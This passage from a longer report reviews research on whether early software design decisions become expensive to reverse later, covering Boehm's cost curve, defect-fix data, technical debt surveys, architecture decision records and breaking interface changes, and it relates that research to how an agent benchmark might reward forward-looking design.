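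METR could test this by asking its reviewers to record why they rejected each design, and whether the problem would have shown up before or after people started using it. For programming tasks, it could ask a second agent to add a feature to each finished program, and lower the first agent's score for any extra work this required. METR would not need to time more people on the original task, and agents would have a reason to spend the extra three hours on design B.

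## How often real software projects pay late for early decisions

METR's tasks end when the agent submits its work. A real project can continue for years, so an early mistake has time to become hard to fix. The evidence that this usually happens is weaker than one might expect, especially for ordinary mistakes, even though many software engineers assume it does.

### Boehm's cost curve

In 1976, the software engineer Barry Boehm reported that mistakes become much more expensive to fix as a project goes on, and his 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, made the claim famous. According to figures that later writers took from the book, correcting a mistake in a program's requirements costs 5 times as much during design as during the requirements stage, 10 times as much during coding, and 50 times as much during testing. For large projects, Boehm's curve shows the cost rising about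 100-fold before delivery.

The usual explanation is that people build on the mistake. Changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. A requirement is therefore a commitment that becomes harder to reverse as more work depends on it.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the data behind the claim. Boehm's curve drew on large systems from the 1970s at IBM, the defence contractor TRW, and the telephone companies GTE and Bell Labs. The individual data points are not available, and it is unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money for two of the four sources. Many programmers at the time still used punch cards, so even a small correction could be slow.

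Nearly every later reference that Menzies and colleagues found led back to Boehm's book or related work. For example, a 2004 NASA report lists nine earlier estimates, but only Boehm's came from data on real projects. Several of the others were made-up examples, and one came from a pen-and-paper exercise.

The few other studies of real projects have conflicting results. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM reported that mistakes in large projects cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery as early on. But at one NASA centre, fixing certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Boehm also found that the cost of fixing mistakes rose less steeply over the course of small projects.

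### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and design software. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time in minutes and record the stages at which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers estimated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it dealt with.

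| Where the mistake arose | Median minutes to fix: first review | Integration testing | System testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

The largest increase in the table is about 2.5-fold, far below Boehm's 50-fold. Fix times varied so much between defects that only one difference between stages was statistically significant. Planning mistakes took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing.

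Slow fixes didn't become dramatically slower either. The slowest tenth of fixes for requirements defects took more than 42 minutes each in the first review and more than 126 minutes each in system testing. Two hours is very little in a project that typically took hundreds of working days. The difference between review and testing times may exaggerate the increase, because reviews probably catch many of the easy mistakes and leave harder ones for later tests.

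However, these were small projects, with medians of six people, 61 days and 4,200 lines of code. The data also stop before delivery, so they don't cover changes to software that customers already use. And the averaging could hide an occasional fix that took much longer than the others. If a test session leads to nine 5-minute fixes and one that takes 5 hours, the method records 34.5 minutes for each of the ten.

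The study is good evidence that ordinary mistakes in small projects don't become many times harder to fix within a couple of months. A benchmark task lasting hours or days is more like these projects than like a large system from the 1970s.

### What a defect log leaves out

The developers counted something as a defect only if they had to change it to make the product correct. Slack's early database layout would hardly have counted, because it stored and returned messages correctly for years. A team that keeps working around an awkward layout may log dozens of small tasks without recording the layout as the cause. If the team later replaces the layout, it will probably record the work as a new project.

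In a PhD thesis, Verdecchia attributes architectural problems of this kind to choices that may have been suitable, or even the best available, at the time. Tools can readily detect poor code, but architectural problems are hard to detect, and teams often avoid fixing them because the work is so extensive. A study of repair times can't include repairs that nobody attempts, so the mistakes that would take the most work to fix are probably the most likely to be missing.

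Menzies and colleagues make a similar exception for very large systems. They suggest that early decisions about such a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to change, while teams can easily revise the smaller programs within it.

### What developers blame

Programmers use the term *technical debt* for shortcuts and design choices that create extra work later, like interest on a loan. *Measure It?* (Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues, 2015) surveyed software staff at two multinational companies and a US government research lab. Of the 1,831 people who began the survey, 536 answered every question.

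In the survey, 544 people ranked 14 possible sources of technical debt for their own project. Bad architecture choices ranked highest, with 54% placing them in their top three. One respondent described a platform that had not been designed to scale, so moving to a smaller chip took about four person-years. In a separate question, 75% of respondents agreed that dealing with technical debt had consumed "a painful chunk of project resources".

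Ernst and colleagues concluded that other people had made most of the decisions behind the technical debt much earlier. These decisions were probably deliberate and may have looked right until circumstances changed. This fits the idea that early decisions can cause problems later, but it also suggests that many of those problems were not foreseeable when the decisions were made.

The survey can't show how many such decisions a project contains, because a single bad choice made ten years ago could lead a respondent to rank architecture first. People who care about technical debt were also more likely to respond, and the researchers' institute is well known for its work on architecture, which may have influenced the answers.

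### How much time they lose

*Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (Besker, Martini and Bosch, 2019) describes a study in which 43 developers at six companies reported twice a week how much time they had lost to technical debt. Across 473 reports over seven weeks, they reported losing an average of 23.1% of their working time, with a median of 17.1%. In a second study, 47 developers at a German company reported an average loss of 28.5% on 177 pieces of work. In an earlier survey, 258 software practitioners each gave a single overall estimate, and these averaged 36%, so people may overestimate the loss when they aren't tracking it.

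Not all of this time is lost to decisions that are hard to reverse. Problems with testing had the strongest link to lost time, followed by problems with code and then architecture. A team can often add a missing test or tidy a confusing function in an afternoon. But in 24% of the reports, developers said they had to take on more technical debt because of existing debt, though usually only a little.

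The figures also leave out the time that shortcuts saved. In the earlier example, a team that builds design A in 2 hours and later loses 2 more to its limitations would report 2 hours lost to debt, even though it spent 4 hours in total and design B would have taken 5. So we can't conclude that developers would have had 23% more time if their predecessors had looked further ahead.

### Counting the decisions that teams replace

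Some teams record each important design decision in a short document called an architecture decision record, and normally mark the record as superseded when they replace the decision. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) covers 1,060 of these records from 36 open-source repositories. Teams had superseded 66 of them, or 6.2%. The share rises to about 8% if the 283 records with no readable status are left out. In 29 of the 36 repositories, teams had superseded at least one record.

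These numbers could overstate or understate the problem. A superseded record may describe a minor change, or a temporary solution that the team always meant to replace. But some of the decisions are presumably recent and could still be replaced. Teams may also keep their worst decisions because replacing them would take too much work, and the count would miss those.

Many decisions also go unrecorded. *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects* (Buchgeher, Schöberl et al., 2023) found that about half of the GitHub repositories with architecture decision records had only one to five of them.

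Sandulu and colleagues also examined which decisions depend on earlier ones, by asking whether reversing the earlier decision would force the team to review the later one. This test is close to the definition of a commitment. For example, the team behind a publishing tool for the British government's website decided to save every revision of a document in the tool's own database. That decision depends on an earlier one to have a local database, although the team didn't mention the earlier decision when recording the later one.

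For each of 60 decisions, two AI models read up to 40 earlier records from the same repository and judged which of them the decision depended on. Both models found a dependency in 61 of 1,529 pairs, or 4%. On average, each decision depended on about one earlier decision, and 14 of the 60 depended on none. The typical figure is probably lower, because two thirds of the sample referred to an earlier decision, compared with about 15% of all records. Most recorded decisions therefore seem to have few later decisions that depend on them, although a lot of code may still depend on them.

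Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three cases where replacing a decision left a later one out of date, though they looked for unmentioned dependencies in just 30 of the 66 replacements. Teams may have updated the later decisions promptly, or mostly replaced decisions that little else depended on.

It is also often hard to tell from the records whether anyone saw the trouble coming, because many of them skip the stage when people would have discussed the decision. According to de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, about 63% of 5,800 records already had the status "accepted" when developers first added them.

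### Databases and public interfaces

*Analyzing the Adoption of Database Management Systems* (Paiva, Maximino and colleagues, 2026) searched the histories of 362 popular open-source Java projects for signs of 50 database systems and found that 234 projects had used at least one. Only about 10% of projects that adopted MySQL or PostgreSQL, two of the most popular systems, later removed it. The removal rate was 23.5% for HyperSQL, which projects often combined with other databases early on.

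Removing a database doesn't necessarily mean that anybody had to move data. Many of these projects work with several databases, so their developers may have only dropped support for one. A project may also keep a database because it was a good choice or because it would be hard to replace.

Changes to the layout of data in a database are harder to count, because programmers often edit the code that describes the data without changing the layout. *Evolution Language Framework for Persistent Objects* (2025) found thousands of such edits in the histories of several open-source Java programs, so counting every edit would greatly exaggerate how often the layout changes.

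There is more evidence on public interfaces. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) reviews 97 studies of breaking changes, which are interface changes that can stop other people's programs from working. In one study of Java libraries, a median of 14.78% of interface changes broke compatibility, but they affected a median of only 2.54% of the programs that used the library. In another study, 1,211 of 3,075 web interfaces (39%) had a callable address that was removed before being marked as due for removal.

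Library developers in the Java and JavaScript studies made breaking changes more often to tidy or improve a design than to add features, so many of these changes undo earlier design decisions. This suggests that developers fairly often regret an interface but also often manage to change it.

Few programs break when a library they use releases a new version, partly because their developers often don't install it. In one study, developers ignored 69% of releases. But waiting can make the eventual update harder. In another study, updating a Java library to the next version caused a failure 4.35% of the time, compared with 11.58% when jumping straight to the latest version.

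Some breaking changes are also hard to notice. Of 1,519 breaking changes in JavaScript packages, 68% altered what the code did without altering how programmers call it. A program can then keep running but produce different results. For example, after the Python library Scikit-Learn changed one default setting, the accuracy of a sample model rose from 5% to 82% without any warning. A similar change could also lower accuracy without warning.

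By convention, developers of Java libraries save breaking changes for major releases, which increase the first part of the version number. The share of other releases that contained breaking changes fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. Either developers got better at avoiding these changes or they moved more of them to major releases, where users expect them.

### The case for evolutionary design

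Kent Beck's *Extreme Programming Explained* (2000) argues that changes can stay easy to make throughout a project if programmers write automated tests, choose the simplest design that meets today's needs, and keep tidying the code as those needs change. Martin Fowler also supports this approach, often called evolutionary design.

In the two-design example, this approach keeps the switching time *s* small enough that A stays the better choice. The team also avoids spending time on requirements that never come.

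The results from the 171 projects fit this argument but don't prove it. Menzies and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the teams used such methods, and the projects' small size and better programming tools could also explain why fixes stayed easy. Respondents to the survey by Ernst and colleagues rarely mentioned tidying or restructuring their code. Perhaps few of their teams did it, or the teams that do it have little technical debt to report.

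The main objection is that tidying code doesn't reorganise data that customers have already stored. *Schema Evolution in Interactive Programming Systems* (2024) explains that programmers usually have to write custom code to move data to a new layout. Moving the data is much harder if the database has to stay online or the data is spread over many machines, and Slack faced both problems. Public interfaces are also an exception, because their developers can't tidy the programs other people have written to use them, as the move to Python 3 showed.

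It makes sense to spend more time on the first design of data and public interfaces than evolutionary design would otherwise recommend, because changing them later can take years, even in the small steps that its supporters can propose. Slack kept the old and new versions working side by side when it moved its databases, and the move still took three years.

### A rough estimate

None of these sources can show how many decisions pass all four tests.

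| Evidence | Late cost? | Costly to reverse? | Foreseeable? | No standard rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to fix defects | Partly | Yes, for defects | No | No |
| Developers' views on the sources of debt | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Time lost to debt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Superseded decision records | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Breaking interface changes | Partly | Partly | No | No |

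A better study would take a random sample of decisions from old projects, including ones that nobody replaced. Researchers would estimate how much work each would take to undo, then check what the team knew when it made the decision and whether standard advice already covered it. They would also need to include projects written largely by agents, since the figures above mostly describe code that people wrote. Agents can make rewriting much faster, as they did for Bun, but results from SlopCodeBench suggest they may also let their code get messier.

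Most projects lasting several years probably contain at least one decision whose drawbacks appear late and that is hard to reverse, and many probably contain a handful. This is a cautious guess based on the survey answers and the replaced records, not a measured rate. Probably fewer of these decisions are also foreseeable and not covered by a standard rule, but there is no good basis for estimating how many.

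Even if nearly every long project contains a decision that is hard to undo, very few short tasks need to contain one. Suppose a 20,000-hour project includes four of these decisions, spread evenly. A random eight-hour task from that project would have about a 0.16% chance of containing one. If two of the four fall within the first 200 hours, an eight-hour task from that period would have about an 8% chance. Tasks in which an agent starts a new program and chooses its data layout and interfaces are therefore much more likely to contain decisions that are hard to undo than tasks in which it adds a feature to an established program.
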